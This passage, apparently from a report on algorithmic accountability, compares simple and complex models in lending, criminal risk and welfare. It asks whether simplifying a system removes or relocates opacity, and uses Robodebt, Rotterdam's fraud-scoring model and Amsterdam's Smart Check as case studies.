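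Tests on data from a single place and period may overstate how well complex models perform. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares linear and flexible models when conditions change. Suppose a flexible model has learned that missed payments matter less for people in secure jobs, so it adds 10 points to an applicant's score. If a recession reduces the right adjustment to 4 points, the flexible model is off by 6, while a linear model that never made the adjustment is off by 4. If the right adjustment falls only to 6, the flexible model is more accurate. Lin and colleagues prove that, in an idealised case, the linear model is more accurate when less than half of the more complicated pattern carries over. They stress that linear patterns can break down too, and that flexible models do better when complicated patterns stay stable.

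Simple models cannot match complex ones on images, speech and language. A points table can't transcribe a phone call, recognise a face or answer a customer's question. Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters much more for this kind of data, but thinks that developers can build some interpretability into neural networks. She describes one that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph, such as the head or throat, with typical examples from its training data and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the networks it was based on. The final sum is easy to follow, but a neural network still calculates the similarities, so the model remains complex even though it is easier to interpret.

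### Whether people oversee simple models better

A simple model might still be worth some loss of accuracy if its users caught more of its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model. In the first experiment, the model had either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

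Participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing the model's prediction. However, they followed the model no more closely than people with the eight-input black box, even though participants would have done better on average by copying its predictions.

The more surprising result was that people who could see the model's formula corrected a large error less than people who could not. Both formulas greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, because they added $350,000 for each bathroom and took no account of the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms.

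The second experiment used prices closer to the national average and produced the same pattern. In the third, participants gave their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, people who saw the formula corrected the model less, as before, unless they were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the details of the formula overloaded people, who then missed what was odd about the apartment. Participants may also have stuck too closely to their guesses about the model's prediction.

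Something similar could happen at the bank. Its points table approves anyone without missed payments, even someone with huge debts. A loan officer busy checking the addition might not notice the debts. A warning about unusual applications, or a rule that officers form their own view first, might help more than showing them the table. But the participants were ordinary people pricing apartments, and a trained officer might do better.

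Later studies add little support for simple models. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people predicted bike demand with help from a model. Their average error was 108.75 with a transparent model and 115.90 with a black box, a difference that was not statistically significant. Letting people change the model's predictions had a larger effect. The average error was 128.3 among those who could not change them and 100.0 among those who could change them freely.

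Bell and colleagues also tested how well 168 people from education and 168 from the property industry understood their models. Participants tried to predict a model's output and name its most important input. They did about equally well with complex and interpretable models, and found the interpretable ones more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree assumed that the first question was the most important, which was not always true. Some participants misunderstood the task of naming the most important input, so those scores are probably too low.

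*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows how hard oversight can be, though it did not compare simple and complex models. On questions where the AI had low confidence, participants who saw its two best answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers. As in the apartment experiments, how people worked with the model seems to have mattered a lot.

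### What a forum gains from a simple model

A simple model can help a forum such as a regulator or a court even if it doesn't help the loan officer who uses it. These experiments tested people who used a model on one case after another, whereas a regulator or a court can read the rule before or after its use, and with more time. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read their own model in much the same way. They could design the unusual apartments because they saw from the formula that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box.

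Anyone can reproduce a simpler model's decision. The applicant, the bank's auditor and a judge can each work out the applicant's score from the same file, and the bank has to explain any difference from the score it recorded.

The rule is also visible, so people can object to it. The three rules for reoffending predict an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even if he has never committed an offence. A court could see this without an expert and might well find it unacceptable. But reading a rule does not reveal all of its effects. The rule lists that competed with COMPAS had similar racial gaps in their errors, with far more false predictions of arrest for Black people than for white people, and a forum would need statistics to find this out.

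Finally, a simple model leaves the bank with fewer technical excuses. Cofone and Strandburg think people often overstate technical opacity, but sometimes nobody can know why a neural network made a decision. A bank that uses a points table can't give that excuse. If an applicant asks why a missed payment lowers the score by 15 points, the bank has to justify the number. It can say that the number came from training, but that only partly answers the question if other tables would have predicted repayment equally well.

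### Rules for choosing a model

Rudin suggests two laws. The stronger one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

The stronger law would need to define equal performance. The models in the housing study are nearly equal in overall accuracy, but seven points apart on the cases the assessors would visit. The weaker law seems more practical, because it would give a forum the numbers and let it judge whether the gain was worthwhile. However, a company that wanted to sell a black box would have little reason to build a good simple model for comparison. Rudin complains that researchers already put less effort into the models they compare with their own, so someone independent should probably check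 the comparison.

The UK has guidance on this choice but no such law. *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, from the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells organisations to consider their sector, the possible effects on people and the type of data. It advises them to prioritise an interpretable model and avoid black boxes for social or demographic data, because of the risk of discrimination. It accepts more complex models for some biological or physical data, and recognises that the best systems for images and speech are likely to be opaque. It says that standards of justification in financial services largely dictate the use of "fully transparent and easily understandable" systems for lending.

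The guidance still allows black boxes if an organisation has considered the risks, can manage them and adds tools that explain the results well enough. It also calls for a record of how the organisation made the choice, which would give a forum something to examine. The condition about tools may be hard to meet, since in tests popular explanation methods have sometimes done little better than guessing.

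The ICO found that some banks and insurers use interpretable models for decisions about customers, but run opaque "challenger" models on the same data for comparison. It wants them to document this, and to hold a challenger to the same standards of explanation if its results influence actual decisions. A bank that runs a challenger already knows roughly how much accuracy it gives up by using a simple model, so it could easily report the figures that Rudin's weaker law would require.

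## Where opacity goes when a system is simplified

A bank that follows the ICO's advice and scores every loan applicant with a points table could still refuse people for reasons that nobody at the bank understands, if the numbers that go into the table come from something more complicated. Simplifying the model would then move the opacity to another part of the system instead of removing it.

### Two forms of the relocation claim

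The strong form of the relocation claim is that making one part of a system easier to understand always makes the other parts harder to understand by the same amount. The weak form is that opacity often moves to other parts of the system, so a simpler model does not by itself show that the whole system has become easier to understand.

Both forms concern everything that turns facts about an applicant into a decision, including the data suppliers, the training process, the cut-off and the staff. They also depend on who is trying to understand the system, since a credit bureau's engineers may understand what a court does not.

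The strong form of the claim is hard to prove because nobody knows how to add the opacity of a neural network to that of a loan officer's judgement. A single case in which one part becomes simpler and nothing else becomes harder to follow would be enough to disprove it.

Suzuki and Wang's inequality is probably the closest thing to a conservation law. They proved that a completely faithful explanation has to be long if the model performs well on a complex task. For a given level of performance, the full explanation therefore has a minimum length. A model can be far more complicated than its task requires, and a bank can remove that excess without moving it elsewhere. To simplify the model beyond the minimum, the bank has to move the complexity somewhere else or accept less accurate predictions.

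### A points table with a risk band

Suppose the bank stops counting missed payments itself and buys a risk band from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's borrowing and sells assessments of them. The new table is as short as the old one.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value | 50 |
| Bureau's risk band: A, B, C or D | 0, −10, −20 or −30 |
| Each year in the current job, up to 10 | +1 |
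| Debts below 30% of income | +10 |
| Score needed for approval | 40 |

The refused applicant is in band D, the lowest. She scores 50 − 30 + 4 + 0 = 24, as before, and can still check the addition. But the 30-point deduction that led to her refusal now comes from the bureau's model, which could be a neural network with hundreds of inputs that the bureau keeps secret.

Under the old table, she could work out that removing the stranger's missed payment would bring her to 39. Now the effect depends on how the bureau's model processes her corrected file.

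| Her band after the correction | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| D | 24 | Refuse |
| C | 34 | Refuse |
| B | 44 | Approve |
| A | 54 | Approve |

Nobody at the bank can tell her which row applies. A regulator could see from the old table that a missed payment never raised a score and that shopping at the discount store made no difference. It can't check either in the bureau's model, which might penalise shopping at the store. The model might also take her debts into account, in which case the bank counts them twice.

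If a bank used to run its own neural network on applicants' full credit records, switching to this table simplifies its own model and moves the opacity to the bureau. If it used to count missed payments, the switch makes a readable system more opaque without simplifying anything. The table looks the same in both cases, so a forum can learn very little from its length.

### Inputs that carry more than their names

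The risk band is an extreme case of a problem that Lipton raised in 2016. He doubted that linear models are always easier to interpret than neural networks. A neural network can work on fairly raw data, but a linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs to perform as well. Developers calculate these from the raw records, as with "three-month card spending relative to the seasonal average". Someone can read the weight on such an input without knowing what the input measures or how an applicant could change it.

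Some researchers have tried to solve this by training a neural network to produce inputs with readable names. In a concept bottleneck model, one network turns raw data into concepts, and a second model uses only those concepts to make the prediction. A bank could use a network to turn an applicant's bank statements into scores for "steady income" and "regular saver", then put those scores into a points table.

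However, the concepts can contain hidden information. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a network to answer two questions, "is this a 4?" and "is this a 5?", and a second network to use the answers to predict whether the digit was odd or even. They had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer to both questions was always no. The second network should have been right half the time, but was right 69% of the time.

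This worked because the first network gave probabilities instead of single answers. A digit that looked a little like a 4 got a slightly higher probability of being a 4, and the second network learned about the digit's shape from these small differences.

Another experiment used three independent numbers. The task was to predict whether at least two of them were positive, but the model had concepts for the signs of only two. Those two signs determine the answer half the time and otherwise leave both answers equally likely, so a network given only the true signs reached an AUC of 0.875. The concept model reached 0.999 because, during training, it had learned to encode information about the third number in the two concepts that were supposed to describe the others.

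If the same thing happened at the bank, an applicant's "steady income" score could contain information about where she shops. The points table would show how much steady income counted, and the bank would quote that figure in its letter, but both would be misleading.

Mahinpei and colleagues tried the obvious fixes. They trained the concept network without using the final task, added a spare concept to capture anything the others missed, and removed correlations between concepts. None of these fully solved the problem. Even yes-or-no concepts with no meaning captured more information about the digits than one might expect.

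*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some of this leakage is harmless or even necessary, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. For example, a model that has to identify reptiles without a concept for scales will do badly unless it gets information about scales some other way. The paper tests whether a model's prediction improves when an expert corrects a concept, and shows that developers can train leaky models to pass this test without losing accuracy.

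That is a good defence of the models for a radiologist who wants to correct a diagnosis, but it is less convincing for a court. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that people can't fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning from its concepts, but replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions. Still, a refused applicant might prefer a less accurate model whose second stage used only the plain answers on its list.

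A forum can at least ask how much leakage there is. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the outcome, c the yes-or-no concepts and ĉ the graded scores, and H measures how uncertain the outcome remains. The leakage is zero if the scores add no information about the outcome once the yes-or-no concepts are known. The bank could run a rougher test by replacing the scores with yes or no and seeing how much worse its predictions become.

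### Simple models that are hard to explain together

A system can be complex even when each model in it is simple. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied how much computation it takes to explain ensembles, which combine the votes of several models, in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* One task was to find the smallest number of inputs that must change to reverse a decision.

This is easy for a single linear model, because a program can try the most valuable changes first. For an ensemble of just two linear models, no method can solve every case quickly as the number of inputs grows, unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

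Suppose the bank in the loan example has one points table for repayment and another for fraud, and approves only people who pass both. A change that adds many points to an applicant's score on one table may add few on the other, or even subtract some. A program may therefore have to try combinations of changes. With ten yes-or-no inputs there are only 1,024 possible applicants, which a computer can check almost instantly, but with a hundred there are about 10³⁰, too many to check one by one.

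Bassan and colleagues prove that ensembles can remain intractable to explain even if every model in them has a small fixed size. Using fewer models does help if they are decision trees, because a program can explain a small number of trees efficiently. A regulator might therefore gain nothing by asking for smaller trees, but asking for fewer trees could make the system much easier to explain. However, an explanation that a computer finds quickly may still confuse an applicant.

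### Rules that could have been different

People can fully understand a bank's rule without knowing why the bank chose it over another that works equally well. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) introduced the term "predictive multiplicity" for cases where competing models of similar quality make conflicting predictions about the same people. They found severe conflicts even among linear models.

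Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, used data from RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending, to build 78 scoring models with whole-number points. The models all had similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups. Two models picked at random agreed on about 91% of the people released in 2019, but for about 30% of those people, at least one of the 78 models disagreed with the others. Most of these people were close to the cut-off.

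Anyone could check the sums in any of the 78 models. But someone with a high score might have had a low one if the developers had picked another model, and checking the chosen model would not reveal this.

This is only partly relocation, because complex models can be arbitrary too. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which concerns medical AI, found that higher-capacity models can be both more accurate and more stable. Simplifying a model may therefore leave the arbitrariness unchanged or increase it. The paper also cites Creel and Hellman's view that an isolated arbitrary decision is not wrong in itself.

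Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models assigns. In their test, this policy wrongly labelled 28% of the people who did not reoffend as likely to do so, compared with 43% for a single scoring model. It also missed 31% of those who did reoffend, up from 17%. The policy replaces an accidental choice between models with a deliberate one, which the prison service can defend and people who care more about public safety can openly object to.

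### How the model learned

A simple model can also inherit opacity from how its developers made it. Suppose the bank trains a neural network, fits a points table to imitate it, and then deletes the network. Anyone can follow the table, but its numbers come from a training process that may be very hard to understand.

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish between not knowing what a finished network has learned and not understanding how it learned it. They compare training to complex natural systems, such as ant colonies or populations of predators and prey, and identify three sources of difficulty.

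Training is sensitive to how developers set the network's initial weights. In one set of experiments, the choice of method changed the error on new data by up to 12%. Training also involves feedback, because each weight changes in response to the whole network's errors and the change then affects those errors. Training also depends on the data and the order in which the network sees them. In another experiment, an imperceptible alteration to one training image changed the network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

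Even with the code, the data and all the settings, researchers can find it hard to predict how training will go. Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible, though they make an exception for models built to be interpretable from the start. They do not argue that simplifying a system moves its opacity elsewhere.

If the bank trained its points table directly on data about past borrowers, an auditor could repeat the training. If it copied the table from a neural network, the auditor could check how well the table imitates the network, but might have trouble finding out why the network treated missed payments as it did.

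### What a simple rule leaves out

Leaving an input out of a rule does not always remove its influence. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved a result about this that also challenges the idea that simple rules are fairer. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, consider a decision-maker who ranks applicants and accepts them from the top. They measure efficiency by how good the accepted applicants are on average, and equity by the share who come from a disadvantaged group. Their main assumptions are:

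- Group membership makes no difference to how good an applicant is once all the other features are known.
- One group is disadvantaged, in the sense that its members are less common the better the combination of features.
- No two averages happen to be equal by coincidence.
- A simple rule fixes the values of some features, ignores the rest, and gives everyone who matches the same average score. At least some of the people it treats alike must really differ.

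Under these assumptions, every simple rule has a more complex alternative that is at least as efficient and at least as equitable no matter how many people the decision-maker accepts, and is both more efficient and more equitable for at least some of those numbers.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank, half from an advantaged group A and half from a disadvantaged group D.

| Steady job | Savings | Chance of repaying | People in group A | People in group D |
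|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90% | 240 | 60 |
| Yes | No | 60% | 120 | 80 |
| No | Yes | 50% | 80 | 120 |
| No | No | 20% | 60 | 240 |

(These round numbers produce a few coincidences, but tiny changes to the chances of repaying would remove them.)

The bank can make 300 loans. Under a simple rule based only on jobs, it picks 300 of the 500 people with steady jobs at random. Under the improved rule, it first approves the 60 people in group D who have both a job and savings, then picks 240 at random from everyone else with a job.

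| Rule | Expected to repay | Loans to group D |
|---|---|---|
| Job only | 234 of 300 (78%) | 84 (28%) |
| Improved rule | 237 of 300 (79%) | 104 (35%) |
| Job and savings, ignoring group | 270 of 300 (90%) | 60 (20%) |

The improved rule does better on both measures, but this is not a general argument for complex models. If the bank only adds savings to the rule (last row), many more people repay but fewer loans go to group D. Kleinberg and Mullainathan report a similar result in their own example. The improved rule also has to use people's group membership, which may be illegal if the groups are defined by sex or ethnicity. And the theorem does not cover every interpretable model, since a points table can use all the features.

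Their second result is closer to the relocation claim. Among people with steady jobs, 80% of group A and 73% of group D would repay, because fewer people in group D have savings. A bank that knows about savings learns nothing more from an applicant's group. If it ignores savings, it can improve its predictions by giving everyone in group D a lower score. Group membership still provides part of the information the bank removed from the rule, and using it harms the disadvantaged group.

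### Discretion that moves to staff

If a simple rule leaves out a factor, the people who apply it may try to account for it anyway. Kleinberg and Mullainathan mention "ban the box" laws in the United States, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. In a large field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial disparities in employer callbacks increased after such laws took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer ask about criminal records relied more on race to guess who had one.

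The application form became simpler, but the decision may have become harder to follow, since employers rarely write down such guesses. A bank could have the same problem if it removed savings from its points table and let loan officers approve "promising" applicants who fell just short. The table would be shorter, but some applicants' results would depend on what each officer considered promising.

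*Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on responsibility in organisations that use algorithmic advice, draws on Wieringa's description of algorithmic accountability as a "networked account", in which several people have to explain and justify their actions at different stages of a system's life. The officers would therefore need to record their reasons as well as the scores.

The bank could also measure how much the scores influence its officers. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a field experiment in college admissions that randomly varied which of two equally accurate models supplied the score a reviewer saw. If officers' decisions changed with the score in a similar test, the choice of model would still matter even though a person made every decision. Otherwise, a forum should examine the officers more closely than the table.

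### Chains of suppliers

The credit bureau may rely on other companies too. It might buy income estimates from a data company that uses an AI developer's language model, which runs on a cloud provider's computers. The bank's part can then be very simple because other organisations carry out most of the steps.

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, show how large these networks can get. Starting from 36 developers of AI models, they collected more than 13,000 public documents and used a language model to extract the relationships between organisations. The resulting map includes about 9,700 organisations but is still incomplete, partly because public documents leave out private deals. A forum trying to trace the bureau's risk band could find that the contracts it needs are private.

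Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what an organisation can see along its supply chain. The bank may know its bureau but not the bureau's suppliers. *Position is Power* (2025) describes a similar problem with system prompts, the standing instructions given to a language model. Several organisations in a chain can add instructions that change the model's behaviour, but each sees only its own.

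*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation at the end of a chain may not learn about a risk. A supplier may keep the risk confidential, or may not know that it created one. The risk may also come from the way several suppliers' products interact, and may then appear only when someone uses the finished system. For example, the bureau's band and the bank's deduction for high debts might each be reasonable, but together they could count the same debts twice.

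Cabrera, Schooling and colleagues (2024), in *The Systems Engineering Approach in Times of Large Language Models*, warn that using language models as components makes explanation a problem for the whole system. Engineers may know that a component works without knowing why, which the paper calls "intellectual debt", and this makes faults harder to trace.

### Cases where opacity disappears

These mechanisms are good evidence that opacity often moves, but the study of Catalan prisons contains a counterexample to the claim that it always does. An outside audit had recommended replacing RisCanvi with CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. Singh and Castillo compared CatBoost with their simpler scoring models on the people released in 2019.

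| | CatBoost | Scoring models |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 70.7% | 70.0% |
| Largest gap between groups in false positive rates | 11.4 points | 2.5 points |

(Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for people who reoffended and for those who did not.)

Both methods started from the same information about each person. If the prisons chose a scoring model instead of CatBoost, nobody would have to explain how CatBoost combined its decision trees, and no supplier or member of staff would have to do what the trees had done. Predictive multiplicity would remain, but choosing the simpler model would not create it.

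The three rules for reoffending are another example. They were about as accurate as COMPAS, without its secret formula or its long survey.

In other cases, simplifying a system makes it less accurate but does not move the opacity elsewhere. With the simple model in the housing study, assessors would have visited more wrong addresses, but they would have had no new calculation to understand.

So the strong form is false. At most, a weaker form holds when a bank insists on the same performance and its model is already no more complicated than the task requires.

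### When relocation is an improvement

Supporters of simple models can accept the weak form and still argue that moving opacity is sometimes worthwhile, because its new location may be easier to inspect or may belong to someone who has to answer for it.

The credit bureau illustrates both advantages. A regulator would have ten models to investigate if ten banks each ran their own neural network, but only one if they all bought the same risk band from the bureau. The bureau could also have its own duties. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the duty to explain CK's credit assessment to her belonged to the company that made it.

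Moving a decision to a loan officer can help for similar reasons. A forum can ask the officer what he considered and compare his answer with the file, and courts have much more experience questioning people than examining neural networks.

This reply is convincing as long as the forum can examine the place the opacity has moved to. A regulator that can't demand the bureau's records is worse off than one that has to investigate ten banks it supervises. Mistakes also do more harm when the banks share a bureau, because the stranger's missed payment could lead all ten to refuse the applicant a loan.

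According to a review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper, published on Jotwell, where legal scholars discuss recent work, a supply chain often has no single organisation that a forum can legitimately hold accountable for a result, yet most proposed rules assume that some entity controls the system and can answer for it. Suppliers may also be in different countries, which lets them choose the law that suits them.

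*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests dividing responsibility according to what each organisation contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, without reducing the responsibility of the organisation that uses the system. That seems better than looking for one culprit, but a forum would need evidence from the whole chain. Certification and independent audits could supply some of this. Tran (2026) warns in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that such arrangements "both manage and reproduce opacity", since their rules determine who has to disclose what to whom.

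### Questions for a forum

To find out whether simplification removed opacity, a forum should ask about the system before and after the change. Correcting a single record is a good place to start, because an applicant can ask about it without technical knowledge.

| Question | Answer that suggests removal | Answer that suggests relocation |
|---|---|---|
| What would happen if we corrected this record? | The bank can work it out and show the result | The bank has to ask a supplier, or nobody knows |
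| Where does each input come from? | Records that the applicant can check | Another model's score |
| What happens to the predictions if plain yes-or-no facts replace the graded inputs? | They stay about as accurate | They become much less accurate |
| Did the developers train this model directly, or copy it from another one? | Directly, and an auditor can repeat the training | They copied a model that nobody can explain |
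| Who would get a different decision from an equally accurate model? | Few people, and the bank has a policy for them | Many people, or the bank never checked |
| Who now does the work of the part that the bank removed? | Nobody, and the decisions are about as good | Staff who record no reasons, or a supplier |
| Who can make each supplier produce its records? | The bank under its contract, or a regulator | Nobody |

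## Three welfare systems compared

The loan example helps to show what a forum could find out, but not how organisations and forums behave in practice. Three public welfare systems provide some evidence of that. Australia's Robodebt scheme used arithmetic that anyone could follow, but the government did not explain it to the people it billed. Rotterdam used a complicated model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. Amsterdam tested a much more readable model for a similar job and was unusually open about it.

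### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used tax records to look for people who had received too much in benefits. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces much of the official inquiry's overview, explains the method. Employers told the tax office how much they had paid someone over a period, often a whole year. If the total didn't match the earnings that person had declared, the department asked them to explain the difference. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain it or agreed with the total, the department divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period and claimed back benefits for every fortnight in which this average was too high for the benefits paid.

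Suppose a student's benefit is A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $150 in that fortnight. (The real rules were more complicated.) She studies for 16 fortnights, earns nothing and correctly receives the full benefit. For the other ten fortnights of the year she claims no benefit and works full time, earning $26,000. Her employer reports the $26,000 as income for the whole year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

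| | What happened | What averaging implied |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Correct benefit per fortnight | $500 | $75 |
| Correct benefit over 16 fortnights | $8,000 | $1,200 |
| Benefit she received | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Debt | $0 | $6,800 |

A 10% penalty would bring the false debt to $7,480. Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many recipients don't. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that students are especially likely to have uneven earnings because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Averaging could also favour a recipient. Someone who earned $0 and $300 in alternate fortnights would average $150 and appear to owe nothing, although her benefit should have been $75 lower every second fortnight.

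The method was also unlawful, because the law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not comply with the legislation. The proposal sent to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change.

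Recipients knew even less. The Department of Human Services left its compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. It didn't warn those who confirmed their annual income that it would use the figure to calculate a debt, and its debt notices didn't explain the calculation. By 27 January 2017, 76% of those who had been through the online system, or 99,404 people, had debts based on averaging. To dispute a debt, they might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months.

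Recipients, journalists and welfare groups exposed the problem in December 2016 and January 2017. Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman Richard Glenn found in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017) that many people who complained hadn't realised the department would average their income. He also reported that staff used to investigate about 20,000 cases a year and could get details from employers. Under the new system, the department planned about 783,000 reviews a year and expected recipients to get the details themselves.

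Even so, Glenn concluded that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had at the time. By that standard, the student's $6,800 debt would be accurate until she found her payslips. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet submission. The Commission found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared four other people of corruption. It did not refer anyone to prosecutors, partly because key admissions from its investigation would not be admissible in a criminal trial.

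Some people challenged their debts successfully. The tribunal that heard appeals rejected averaging in many cases, but the department kept using it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended publishing first-instance decisions that involve important points of law. Doing so earlier could have helped other recipients use the same argument. The scheme ended soon after the Solicitor-General, the government's top legal adviser, advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging were unlawful.

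The Royal Commission, which a new government set up in 2022, had much more success in getting evidence. According to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), it received over 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses. It found the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the resulting reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such failures.

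Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, put the unlawful debts at $1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people, about 381,000 of whom had paid roughly $751 million. The government had agreed to refund that money, and in 2021 it settled a class action for a further $112 million. The Royal Commission then published many documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen, and these supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office. That claim requires officials to have known they were acting unlawfully or to have been recklessly indifferent to whether they were.

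In June 2026 the court set aside the 2021 settlement and approved a new one, under which the government will pay up to $548.5 million more. This includes $475 million in compensation, over four times the amount in 2021. The difference roughly indicates how much the missing documents were worth to the claimants, although the new settlement also covers more people, including people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death. Claimants who had repaid money can usually take $1,750 without proving a loss, or submit evidence and claim more. The last payments should arrive by the end of July 2028.

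About 125,000 people registered for the settlement, and the scheme has cost the government more than $2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The government had expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years.

### Rotterdam's fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam gave each of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients a risk score between 0 and 1. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of the people with the highest scores. Some only had to provide documents, while investigators searched the homes of others. Small errors could lead to benefit cuts or large repayment demands.

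*Methodology*, by the investigative journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports, describes how the model worked. The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It combined 500 decision trees of up to nine questions, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Someone with enough patience could work through all the trees for one recipient, but would get a sum of 500 small numbers rather than a reason for the model's output.

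People on welfare knew very little about the model. Outside auditors found in 2021 that citizens couldn't tell whether it had flagged them, and that some of its data could lead to biased results, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city paused the model that year. It told Lighthouse that its own assessments had also found bias, which it couldn't remove even after changing the inputs four times. The model's code included a test for whether certain groups were flagged too often, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

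Most of the detail came later from the journalists, who spent nearly two years requesting material under freedom of information law. They first received the code used to build the model, the list of inputs and the city's performance tests, and eventually the trained model. Rotterdam refused to release the training data for privacy reasons, but accidentally sent it to them in the code behind some charts.

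With the model file, the journalists could test one characteristic at a time. For gender, they made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and ran the model on both. They counted someone as high-risk if the score was in the range of the top 10% of the original data. They found that:

- Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be high-risk when everything else stayed the same.
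- People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be high-risk as people with good Dutch.
- Changing only people's ages could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people getting higher scores.
- Parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7, but having one child accounted for only a small part of this. Related facts, such as a past relationship, also raised their scores.
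- A profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be high-risk as a profile of a single Dutch man.

These tests didn't require anyone to understand the 500 trees, and they revealed more than comparing men's and women's actual scores would have. Women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's, but changing gender alone made a difference of almost 0.02. Women's other characteristics, perhaps including better Dutch, had offset part of the effect.

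The training data helped explain the result for age. It included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880. The model therefore had very few examples of young people to learn from, although age was its most important input.

The model was also not very accurate. In Rotterdam's own tests, it was only 50% better than choosing people at random. Random checks had turned up some breach of the rules, deliberate or not, in about 21% of cases. If the model raised that rate by half, more than two in three people it selected would have been investigated with no breach found.

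The city withheld the outcomes of past investigations, so the journalists couldn't calculate error rates for different groups. They could show that the model gave women higher scores, but not whether it was wrong about women more often. They also tested the model on training data in which about half the people had broken the rules, so the exact ratios might differ for the city's whole welfare population.

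van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that people could have spotted the model's racial and gender biases before the city used it, by examining its categories and the history of Dutch welfare. An early look at the list of inputs would probably have raised the right questions about language and gender. But it wouldn't have answered all of them. For instance, Turkish speakers were under-represented in the high-risk group, which few people would have guessed from the list.

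There seems to have been no compensation scheme for people the model had selected. Rotterdam accepted the journalists' overall findings and said it was designing a replacement with "maximum transparency", but declined to share details of the new model.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which new welfare applications needed investigation. Caseworkers normally made this first selection. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of its investigations.

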